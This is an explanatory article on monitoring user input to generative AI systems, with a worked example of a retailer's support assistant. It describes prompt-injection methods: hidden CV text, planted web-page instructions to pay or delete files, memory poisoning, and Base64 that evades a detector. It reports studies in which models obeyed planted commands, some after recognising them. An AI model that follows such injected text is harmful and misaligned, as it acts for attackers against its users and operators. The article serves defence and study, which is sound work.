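# Monitoring user input to generative AI systems: detecting prompt injection and misuse in operation

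## Why user input is a source of risk in generative systems

A generative AI system produces text, images, computer code or actions in response to the material people give it. Language systems usually run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it receives. The operator, the company or agency that runs the system, writes instructions for the model in ordinary language, connects it to documents or other software, and makes the system available to customers or staff. Operating data is everything the system receives while in use, as opposed to the data from which the model learned. It includes questions typed into a chat window, emails, web pages, uploaded files and replies from other programs.

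A generative model receives both instructions and data as text, so anyone who can give it text can try to change what it does. Prompt injection is input that makes a generative system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Input monitoring means recording and examining operating data during use, one input at a time or across many, to detect attacks and misuse. Input screening is the part of monitoring that decides, before the model acts on an input, whether to let that input through.

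### Input checks for a conventional model

Engineers monitored the inputs of machine learning systems long before chatbots. For example, a bank's model for estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan receives the applicant's age, income, existing debt, and years in the current job. The bank's engineers know what each field may hold, so they can write rules to check it. An age of 430 fails a range check, and an empty income field fails a check for missing values.

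They can also compare a new row with the training data. One common measure for tables of numbers is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where x is the new row, μ the average row in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each field varies and how the fields move together. An applicant of 19 with thirty years in the same job has a large distance, although each number alone lies within its range. If the typical distance creeps up over several months, the applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data. Engineers call this drift, and it tells them to distrust the model's estimates until they have retrained it.

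*Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses the heading "anomalous input" for checks that look for input that is invalid or very different from the training data. These checks don't require any knowledge of what an attack looks like. The guide gives the example of a self-driving car trained on vehicles, pedestrians and common animals such as cats and dogs. If a horse appears in the road, the system can detect that it lies outside the training data and slow down, even though nobody wrote a rule about horses.

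Very little of this applies to free text. A text box has no range of allowed values, and any string of characters is a valid message, even if it is full of spelling mistakes or changes language halfway through. A check for missing values catches only empty messages. Format rules are still useful for catching excessive length or invisible characters, but nearly all messages pass them.

The remaining option is to measure how far a new message lies from the usual ones. Engineers can do this by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. OWASP recommends measures of this kind for text, but they capture how unusual a message is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A question about knitting is unusual for a bank's assistant but harmless, while an attack on the same assistant can consist of a few polite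 sentences about an account. OWASP acknowledges that some anomalous input is benign, that some malicious input is not anomalous, and that attackers craft inputs specifically to evade such detection.

A harmful input does not have to come from an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model set up as an email client. The model could summarise emails and send them at the user's request, and it was instructed never to act on requests inside the emails. The user asked for a summary. One of the emails came from a colleague who was planning a team-building event and wanted the recipient to send back a quick confirmation. The model sent it. A detector would have been right to rate the colleague's email as ordinary. It caused harm because a request meant for a person reached a program that could send mail.

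*生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), a guideline on quality management for generative AI from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), observes that the developer of a conventional model knows its final use and possible output values, whereas the input to a generative model can often change the function the model performs. An unusual loan application may get the wrong score from a loan model, but it cannot make that model translate text or send email. The guideline adds that developers find it hard to define clearly which inputs a filter should catch, and that the answer depends on the system's purpose. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a sedative is routine in a hospital's system but unusual in a shoe shop's.

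### How instructions and data become one sequence

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. The post gives the example of a system that helps recruiters sort applications. Such a system typically handles an application in six steps.

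1. The developer writes standing instructions, the system prompt, which tell the model to score whether each CV meets the employer's requirements.
2. A recruiter types a request, perhaps to rank this week's candidates for a post in accounting.
3. The software around the model fetches whatever the request needs. It pulls the CVs from a file store and may also call an outside service, for instance to confirm a qualification.
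4. A further component joins all of this into a single text, the prompt. AIST lists its main ingredients as the system prompt, the user's input, retrieved file data and the replies of external services. Most systems insert markers between the pieces to show which is which.
5. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The markers become tokens as well.
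6. The model calculates, from the whole sequence so far, how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Suppose a candidate adds a sentence to their CV, in white letters on a white background, telling the system to set its criteria aside and approve them for interview. The recruiter sees a normal CV, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour and copies the hidden sentence along with the rest. By the time the text reaches the model, the sentence is a short run of tokens somewhere in the middle of the sequence. If t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far, the model computes P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), and no term in that expression records who wrote which token. The employer's criteria and the candidate's sentence both affect the result through the same calculation, so the candidate has influenced the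 system without ever having access to it.

The markers from the fourth step are supposed to prevent this. Developers train models to prioritize text according to its marker. The system prompt takes priority over the user's input, and the model should use outside material as information without following any instructions in it. If the training worked perfectly, the model would treat the hidden sentence as part of a document and would not obey it.

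In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the markers do this job in four openly available models. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in each of five markers in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output (the label for material from web pages and other outside sources). They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker around a passage from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same under every marker, the probe could learn only from the markers' effect on those activations.

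They then applied the probe to 200 real conversations in which they had placed the users' messages inside tool markers. A model that relied on the markers should have represented these messages as tool output. But the probe gave them, on average, a probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being user text, depending on the model, and at most 20 per cent of being tool output. The models represented text written the way users write as user text, regardless of its label.

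The misreading is also associated with how the models behave. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent, a generative system that can take actions through tools, leak a file by planting a command in a web page. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The agent complied in 2 per cent of attempts when the probe rated the command least like user text, and in 70 per cent when the rating was highest. So these models do have some sense of where text comes from, and it prevents some attacks, but the person who writes the planted text can shift it. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

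Zverev and colleagues approached the same boundary from outside and gave it a definition. Treat a model g as a function with two slots, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d some data, and x a short extra instruction, the probe string. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and E takes the average over many combinations of s, d and x. The first term has the extra instruction among the data, where the model should merely process it. The second has it among the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model that glued its two slots together would behave identically in both cases and score zero. A high score means that position matters, as it should.

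Nobody can compute this score directly for a real model, so the researchers check outputs for telltale words. In one test, the model must judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, but the statement ends with an irrelevant request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of judging the statement. The test set contains 9,160 such items. Among the items where the telltale word appears when the request is placed in the instructions, the score is the share where the word is absent when the request is placed in the data. None of the tested models achieved high separation, and better prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models date from the 2024 generation, and newer ones may well do better on this test, though measurements by Ye and colleagues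 two years later suggest that the underlying problem remains.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen data treated as instructions before, in SQL injection. Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, directly into the SQL query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can alter the query and so read or change the whole database.

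Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. In a search by surname, the program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses this query, working out its grammatical structure and which operations to perform. The program sends the surname separately, as a value for the placeholder. Because the structure is already fixed, no surname can add an operation to it. At worst, the search finds no match. This holds for every possible input, including new attacks, so the programmer needs neither a list of attacks nor a detector.

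Such a guarantee is possible because SQL has a strict grammar and the database handles operations and values differently. Zverev and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in hardware, where processors can mark regions of memory as data that the machine must never execute. All major operating systems adopted this kind of protection more than twenty years ago.

A language model's input has no grammar that could confine the CV to a data-only slot, and there is no separate channel for sending the CV. The model processes the markers around the CV, which look like placeholders, in the same calculation as the words between them, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. A developer who adds a sentence telling the model to treat the CV purely as data only adds more text to the sequence, and under the hood, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'".

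A second route would not solve the whole problem. A programmer can rule out commands in a form that asks for a surname, but an assistant has to accept them, in whatever words the user likes. Many of the documents it handles, such as repair manuals and customers' support tickets, also contain instructions it should use. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who gave it and for what purpose, and syntax cannot express that.

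David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because web developers who see it as one more injection flaw will expect a similar fix and may build as though they had one. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults have since made the flaw rare, but they came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. Companies are now building generative AI into most kinds of application, and they have no equivalent default to use.

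### The confused deputy

The NCSC post says prompt injection is better compared to an older kind of flaw, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request of it, and that the person can get to use those rights for their own ends. Suppose a backup program can read every file on a company's server and will copy any file an employee names into a folder the employee chooses. An intern who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the program to copy it, then reads everyone's salary in the copy. The request succeeds because the program relies on its own right to read the file when it should rely on the intern's.

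Programmers can fix this by attaching the requester's identity to each request and having the program check that person's rights before it copies anything. When the intern asks for the payroll file, the request fails because interns may not read it.

A language model with tools is also a deputy. The email client in the experiment by Zverev and colleagues could send messages in the user's name, and a recruiting system may have the right to book interviews. But the classical fix for a confused deputy requires each request to arrive separately and identify who made it, whereas a prompt combines the requests of the developer, the recruiter and the candidate in a single sequence. Although the software can track where each piece came from, the model has only the markers and the style of the text to go by, and style can outweigh the markers. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently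 confusable deputy". On this argument, developers can fix the classical flaw, but with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage. A language model may therefore be unsuitable for a task if the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

Operators can also use this argument to estimate the danger. The worst result of a successful injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the system has no tools and only shows a summary to one reader, the main danger is a false summary. A system that can read a company's files and send email may send those files to a stranger.

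The post argues from how language models work and reports no experiment of its own, and its doubt that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness is a forecast. Its claim about the present has better support, because the studies by Zverev et al. and Ye et al. measured the missing boundary in two different ways. AIST's guideline notes that most companies build on a model someone else made and cannot repair it themselves. It therefore advises them to place a system outside the model that monitors and cleans its inputs, but warns that the cleaning techniques are immature.

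### Prompt injection, jailbreak and misuse

Four terms cover most of what an operator's monitoring should find. They differ in who writes the text and whose wishes it goes against.

| Term | Who writes the text | Whose wishes it defeats | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | An attacker, who types it into the system | The developer's | A customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions |
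| Indirect prompt injection | An attacker, who plants it in content that the system reads for someone else | The user's, and usually the developer's too | A candidate hides a command in a CV |
| Jailbreak | The user | Those of the developer who has forbidden certain outputs | A user gets a model to explain how to build a weapon |
| Misuse | The user, with or without a technical attack | Those of the operator and the eventual victims | A fraudster asks in plain words for a convincing letter to pensioners |

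The two forms of injection put different people at risk. OWASP points out that in direct injection, the person who writes the prompt also receives the output, so the attack rarely affects other users unless they share a context with the attacker. It can still harm the operator. OWASP's examples include a chat service that embarrassed the delivery company DPD by using offensive language, and another that made statements that might be legally binding. In indirect injection, the victim may be a user who only asked for a summary.

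Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently, which can mislead anyone who compares detectors or reads their test results. OWASP treats a jailbreak as a prompt injection aimed at the safety training a supplier has given a model, and AIST does much the same. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate the two by whose intent the attack violates. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a third party changes the system's behaviour from what the user intended, typically to steal private data or trigger an action such as an unauthorised email. Under that definition, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to reveal confidential instructions has not carried out a prompt injection, but under OWASP's definition he has.

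The word "indirect" has two meanings. AIST applies it to attacks that arrive through an image or a file. OWASP calls it a direct injection when an attacker uploads an image with a hidden instruction, because he controls the input himself, and uses "indirect" for cases where an application automatically pulls in tainted content. The table follows OWASP's usage, which lets the operator distinguish whether the account that submitted the input belongs to the attacker or to the victim. Suspending the account makes sense only if it belongs to the attacker.

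The division that Nasr and colleagues draw affects how a detector has to work. A detector for jailbreaks and misuse can start from the subject of the request, because the forbidden subjects are known in advance. An injected command often has no forbidden subject. "Send a confirmation" is acceptable when the user writes it but not when the system follows it from inside an email, so the detector has to consider where the text came from. Zverev and colleagues make the same point about training: teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it whose requests to obey. Misuse that involves no trick is hard to detect for a different reason, since a fraudster's letter to pensioners may contain no sign of an attack and may differ from a charity's appeal only in its purpose.

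This vocabulary is recent. David C dates "prompt injection" to 2022 and links to a post that the programmer Simon Willison published that September and to the company Preamble's account of the weakness in GPT-3, an early large language model. Zverev and colleagues credit indirect prompt injection to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, which described the problem but did not measure how common it was.

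On 4 August 2026 OWASP published the third version of its list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger rather than the number of attacks. The low count is hard to interpret because an operator who keeps no record of a system's input can seldom tell afterwards that an injection made it misbehave.

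## Listing the inputs and deciding what to watch for

An operator cannot monitor an input without knowing that it exists, so the first task is to list every channel by which text, images or files reach the model. Besides typed messages, a system may read uploaded files, web pages it fetches, replies from tools, notes it saved in earlier conversations, and messages from other agents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can inject instructions through the data or tools a model uses, possibly without any input from the user. For example, a system that sorts a company's email overnight reads whatever strangers have sent. The most reliable starting point for the list is the code that assembles the prompt, because everything the model reads passes through it.

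For each channel, the operator notes who can write to it, what the system could do if the content were hostile, what normal use looks like, and where a monitor could check the content before the model acts on it.

### Who can write to each channel

An input often has more possible writers than it appears to, because a message that seems to come from the user may have been written or sent by someone else. Microsoft (2026) found companies publishing links that open a popular AI assistant with a message already filled in, so a person who clicks one submits somebody else's words. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that other browser extensions could forge the user's click that starts a task in one browser assistant. In both cases, a log that records only the account would attribute the request to the user.

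The people who control an input can also change without notice. Many software companies publish a file of instructions for AI agents that want to install their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 such files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelt or out of date. Some files pointed to web domains that had expired. Anyone could register the free names and decide what an agent would download from them, even though the companies still controlled the files themselves. The researchers tried this with a test program that reported back to them, and an agent ran it within four minutes. An operator who lists an outside page as trustworthy should therefore date the entry and check it again later.

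### A retailer's support assistant

An invented retailer has a support assistant that reads customers' messages and attachments, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The assistant receives 100,000 inputs a day. An input is one message, file or other item that reaches the model. In this example, 20 of the daily inputs, or one in 5,000, are attacks. A real operator would not know the number of attacks in advance and could only estimate it from what the monitoring catches and what staff discover later.

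The retailer also lets other businesses sell through its website, so the assistant reads text from many people who are neither customers nor staff.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Possible harm | Where a monitor can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | Anyone who opens the chat, including someone with a stolen account | An undeserved refund; disclosure of another customer's order | Between the chat window and the prompt, with the account number attached |
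| Attachments | The customer, and whoever made the file | The same, through text hidden in a photo or PDF | After text extraction, with the original file still at hand |
| Results of order lookups | Staff; customers and sellers, through free-text fields such as delivery notes | A change to an order that the customer did not request | At the tool's reply, before it joins the prompt |
| Retrieved pages | Staff, sellers, reviewers and the courier company | False advice to everyone who asks about a product; a fake helpline number | When a page enters the search index, and again when the assistant fetches it |
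| Stored memory | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | A false note that affects later conversations | Before the software saves a note, and when it loads one |
| Messages from other agents | The courier's claims agent, a customer's shopping agent, and anyone whose text those agents read | Payment of a claim that nobody checked | At the interface between the agents |

All six channels feed into the same prompt, so hostile text in any of them could in principle reach any of the assistant's tools. For each channel, the table lists the harms that the people who write its text are most likely to want. A customer gains from an undeserved refund. If refunds go only to the card that paid, an outsider gains nothing from one, but might profit from sending customers to a fake helpline. A seller may want the assistant to praise a product or discourage returns.

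Software converts files and web pages before the model reads them. The monitor has to examine the converted version because text hidden from people can survive the conversion, as it did in the candidate's CV. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email took over a summariser that had no safeguards.

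The conversion also discards evidence that text was hidden. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different instructions they had found planted in real web pages and gave 13 models the pages to summarise, in four input formats. When the models received plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 1.1 per cent for the page's HTML code, which shows how the page hides text, and to 0.2 per cent for the server's complete raw response. These two rates are low partly because the inputs were too long for some models, and 20 to 26 per cent of runs ended in an error. But when the models received a compact snapshot of the page's structure, only 3.5 per cent of runs ended in an error and the models still followed the instruction in only 1.1 per cent, so the clues about hidden text do seem to help. A monitor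 for attachments and pages should have both the extracted text, which shows what the model will read, and the original, which shows whether someone concealed it.

Normal use is easier to describe for actions than for text. In an ordinary refund, a signed-in customer asks for money back, the assistant looks up one of that customer's orders, and the refund is no larger than the price. A refund that nobody in the conversation asked for breaks this pattern, whatever text caused it.

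The retailer should describe normal text separately for each channel. Customers give the assistant orders all day, so a command in a typed message is weak evidence of an attack. Delivery notes also contain commands, but these concern gates and neighbours. A command about refunds would be odd there. Most attachments will be receipts and photographs of damaged goods. Normal use also shifts with events such as a product recall, which can multiply refund requests for a week. If staff record the dates of recalls and sales next to the figures, they can avoid mistaking a busy week for an attack.

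### Three problems with different signals

A user may attack the assistant directly, for example by trying to talk it into a refund that the rules forbid. The useful signals are the message's wording and the account's history, since a user whose attempt fails can rephrase it and try again. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes such attacks as relatively easy to see because the operator can log them where the user types. The retailer can respond by restricting the account.

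When a third party attacks through content, the customer's account provides little evidence of the attack. The customer may only have asked about a kettle whose product page contains a planted instruction. In such cases, the monitor should look for text written for a machine in a place meant for people, signs that someone tried to hide the text, and actions the customer never requested.

Text addressed to an AI can be harmless. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, opens its article on prompt injection by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. A rule that flags every sentence addressed to an AI would also flag this notice.

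A customer who uploads an invoice with hidden instructions may have written them, or may have received the invoice from a dishonest seller. An alert about an attachment should therefore record both the account that uploaded it and where the file came from, and the retailer should not suspend the customer because of the hidden text alone.

A person can also misuse the assistant without attacking it. A customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived can use the same words as an honest one, so the retailer has to look for signs in other records, such as the courier's proof of delivery, earlier claims from the same account, and other accounts at the same address. The 20 daily attacks do not include this kind of fraud, so the retailer has to estimate it separately. Other misuse does show in the text. If someone asks a shop's assistant to write a letter that imitates a bank, the subject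 alone is a reason to look closer.

### Injections found on the public web

Researchers know more about planted instructions on web pages than about those in private inboxes, because anyone can scan the public web. In April 2026, Google reported a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. Early searches mostly turned up research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. Google therefore used software to search for typical phrases, then had its Gemini model assess the intent of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and finally had people review the results.

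Google sorted most of the finds into six categories:

- pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone
- helpful guidance, such as a request to add context to a summary
- attempts to make assistants promote a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy files on the user's machine.

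Google calls only the last two malicious. It saw little sophistication even in those, and most cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The malicious cases increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also leaves out most social media. The figure supports Google's statement that interest is growing, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often a system will be attacked.

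Forcepoint published ten cases from live websites in the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one page that gave AI agents full directions for a $5,000 payment, another designed to obtain an API key (a password that programs use), and a third designed to delete files in what looked like a backup folder. Sewani takes the repetition of similar texts across sites as a sign of organised tooling. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Several of Forcepoint's ten cases also read like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is a request to repeat the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies". Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, which is another reason to be cautious about its more dramatic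 interpretations.

In a much larger count, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking all 27,860 matches, partly by grouping similar ones, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. More than half of the matches were harmless, which supports Sewani's warning that attackers and people who write about attacks use the same phrases. The count is a minimum because a phrase search misses injections that are worded differently.

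The sites' own operators wrote 81 per cent of these texts. Another 18 per cent appeared in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2 per cent in visitors' comments. The retailer's product pages resemble marketplace listings, so the retailer should watch what its sellers write as well as reviews.

To study why people wrote the injections, Khodayari and colleagues added injections found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to protect content or personal data from automated reuse, and 1,521 were meant to influence reputations, for instance by demanding positive reviews. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential data. The categories overlap because one injection can have several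 aims.

Those 13 attempts, and 157 others that tried to make a system run commands, mainly targeted customer-support agents. The numbers are small, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that support agents often have access to customer data and transaction systems. The retailer's assistant can pay out money, so a type of attack that is rare in a survey of the web may still cost the retailer the most.

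Planted text can stay in place for a long time. When the researchers checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, 93 per cent of the copies from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 66 per cent of those from a year earlier. If the retailer screens only new pages, it will miss instructions already in its search index.

Site owners also put instructions in HTTP headers, technical fields that are sent with a web page but do not appear in it. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that the research group Signals Corps examined more than 217 million responses in a 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites sending headers addressed to AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues had found confirmed injections on 285 hosts in their part of the archive, but the difference does not measure growth because Signals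 Corps counted all headers addressed to AI systems, and only some of those were attempts at manipulation. A support assistant seldom needs these fields, so its page-fetching tool can discard them before passing the page to the model.

Some newer cases are plainly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, the attackers built a fake documentation page for programmers, raised its search ranking, and hid text in it telling AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. The payment went to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet, and the key was worthless. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

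A model may not obey an injection on a page. In the summarising test, the 13 models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. However, the test measured only summaries and gave the models no tools to misuse. In six cases a model identified the injection and complied anyway, so an operator cannot treat a model's warning as proof that it resisted.

The retailer's assumed rate of one attack in 5,000 inputs is about 25 times the share of pages with confirmed injections in the count by Khodayari and colleagues. The higher rate may still be realistic, because many of the injections on web pages target crawlers that collect data, while a customer can address the retailer's assistant directly, see how it responds and gain money if an attack works. The rate for a support inbox can't be derived from public pages, so the retailer will have to measure its own by having staff examine a random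 sample of inputs, including those that no detector flagged.

### Text planted in an agent's memory

An assistant with long-term memory saves short notes, for example that a customer prefers email to phone calls. In a later conversation, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. Memory poisoning means planting a false or hostile note among them, so that it influences conversations long after the original input is gone.

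ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration of an attack on a travel assistant. The attacker publishes a page that looks like travel advice but contains hidden text for AI systems. The assistant reads the hidden text with the rest of the page and saves the attacker's claim as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant retrieves the saved claim and recommends a fake company.

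By that time, a monitor that checks only the user's message can't detect the attack, because the question is harmless and the hostile page is no longer in the prompt. The note may look like any other record the assistant has made, with no trace of the hidden formatting. The attack is easier to catch before the software saves the note, while the page is still available for comparison.

Forcepoint's case was a demonstration, but companies already use the technique for advertising. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The buttons opened an assistant with a pre-filled message that asked it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The attempts varied in effectiveness. The Decoder reports that Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking and to review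 and delete saved memories regularly.

Customers may have no way to see what the retailer's assistant remembers, so the retailer has to check the saved memories itself. Suppose a customer claims that a manager has exempted him from returning goods, and the assistant saves this as a fact. Weeks later, that note could lead the assistant to refund an order without a return. If the assistant uses one memory for all customers, a fake helpline number saved from a single seller's page could reach every one of them.

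Forcepoint recommends giving each proposed note a risk score before saving it. The software can then reject a risky note, hold it for review, ask the user to confirm it, or mark it as untrusted. For the retailer, any note that grants a right or changes a payment or contact detail should get a high score, because these facts belong in the order system, where staff control them. The software should also store each note's channel, conversation and date. If staff later discover a hostile page, they can find and delete all the notes that came from it.

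## Methods for detecting prompt injection in a single input

Once the retailer has listed its channels, it can place a detector on each one. A detector is any rule, classifier or model that labels an input as suspicious or harmless. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing protection against prompt injection, divides defences into prevention and detection. Prevention tries to keep the model working on the user's task despite injected commands, for instance by training it to ignore them or by deleting them first. Detection tries to identify inputs that contain an injection, so that the software can refuse them.

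Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *DataSentinel* that a detector is still worth having in front of a model partly hardened against prompt injection, because nobody has yet made a general-purpose model fully resistant. Two figures describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

Suppose the retailer's assistant receives two messages, one harmless and one containing an attack. In the harmless one, a customer asks for a refund for a leaking kettle and tells the assistant to ignore her earlier message because she gave the wrong order number in it. In the other, a customer asks when his replacement toaster will arrive and attaches a letter from the seller about delivery dates. A polite sentence in the middle of the letter asks the system processing it to refund the toaster in full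 and waive the return. The letter is an attack, whoever wrote it.

### Normalising text and matching known phrases

The detector that needs the least computation compares an input with a list of patterns. The same words can be written in many ways, so the software first converts a copy of the input to a standard form. It decodes any passage in an encoding such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It then removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, changes capitals to lower case and reduces runs of spaces to one. Only the detector uses this copy, since these changes could garble a product code or a message in Greek.

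Decoding the input also matters for detectors that need more computation. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, on several kinds of jailbreak. It flagged every prompt built on either of two widely shared templates, but none of those written in Base64.

The software then searches the copy for patterns, usually written as regular expressions, which allow for small variations in wording. A rule might look for a verb meaning "disregard" within a few words of a noun meaning "instructions". Each rule has a severity score, and the software blocks or flags the input when the total for the matching rules is high enough. The operator needs only a list of rules and someone to maintain it.

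David C warns against relying on this approach, known as deny-listing. Attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways, so a filter for known bad phrases stops only attacks that use those phrases.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports results for prompt-shield, an open-source library of detectors that Munirathinam maintains. The library's phrase rules caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public collection of hostile emails, but only 1 of 60 from the deepset collection, where most attacks are paraphrases. They raised no false alarms on deepset's 56 harmless texts. The full set of comparisons required roughly 8,000 scans and took about four minutes without special hardware, or about 30 milliseconds per scan.

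Looser matching catches some of the paraphrases. Munirathinam used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two proteins. The detector aligns an input with each of 187 stored attack phrases and scores the best match. An identical word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and an unrelated word or a gap subtracts 1. This raised the number of attacks detected on deepset from 1 to 14 of 60, but it also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks.

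Munirathinam's study, first published in April 2026, was revised in July to report the phrase rules' results on 8,276 attacks from three published test sets. The rules caught 64 per cent of attacks built with templates from Open-Prompt-Injection, 55 per cent of those from the scanner Garak, and 85 per cent of those in InjecAgent, which plants commands in tool replies. Detection rates varied more by kind of attack than by test set. The rules caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly override earlier instructions and 99 per cent of attempts to extract data, but on average only about 37 per cent of subtle indirect injections, in which the planted request looks like an ordinary task.

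Munirathinam's experiment shows that phrase matching does poorly against injections without telltale phrases. Munirathinam concludes more broadly that input-side detection has a structural ceiling of 35 to 45 per cent on such injections, but the experiment ran only the phrase rules, with the library's classifier and newer detectors switched off, so it leaves open what other methods can do. Even the rules' detection rates on these injections ranged from 12 to 75 per cent. In a separate test on 50 artificial business documents, the rules and two of the newer detectors together caught 22 of 30 planted requests that imitated the tone of the surrounding text. That test was small, but its detection rate of 73 per cent is well above the proposed ceiling.

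The kettle message could trigger the rules, because the customer asks the assistant to ignore something. The toaster letter would probably pass. The retailer could add its own rule to flag any attachment that mentions waiving a return, but honest sellers sometimes offer this, and a dishonest one can word the offer differently.

### Perplexity and changes of style

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

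PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability the model gave each token before it read it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gave every token 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000. The operator needs a small language model that reports these probabilities and a threshold taken from ordinary messages. The cost is one pass of that model over the text.

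Perplexity is useful against attacks optimised by a computer program. Such a program swaps tokens one at a time and keeps the changes that make the target model more likely to follow the injected instruction, whether or not the result is readable. When Liu and colleagues used one to train their detector, the program's final output was a string of word fragments and stray punctuation. A language model assigns a low probability to each token in this string, so the string's perplexity is high.

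Fluent English has low perplexity even when it contains a malicious instruction. The polite request in the toaster letter is as predictable as the sentences about delivery, so both of the retailer's messages pass. Harmless messages can exceed the threshold if they contain serial numbers or heavy misspelling, or if they are in a language the small model handles poorly.

Averaging also hides short passages. Adding 20 tokens of nonsense with a perplexity of 10,000 to a 980-token letter with a perplexity of 20 raises the overall perplexity only to about 23. A detector therefore has to calculate perplexity over short stretches. Munirathinam proposes going further by measuring how unexpected each token is and treating the sequence of values as a signal, in which a planted passage would appear as a sudden spike, but has not yet built or tested this.

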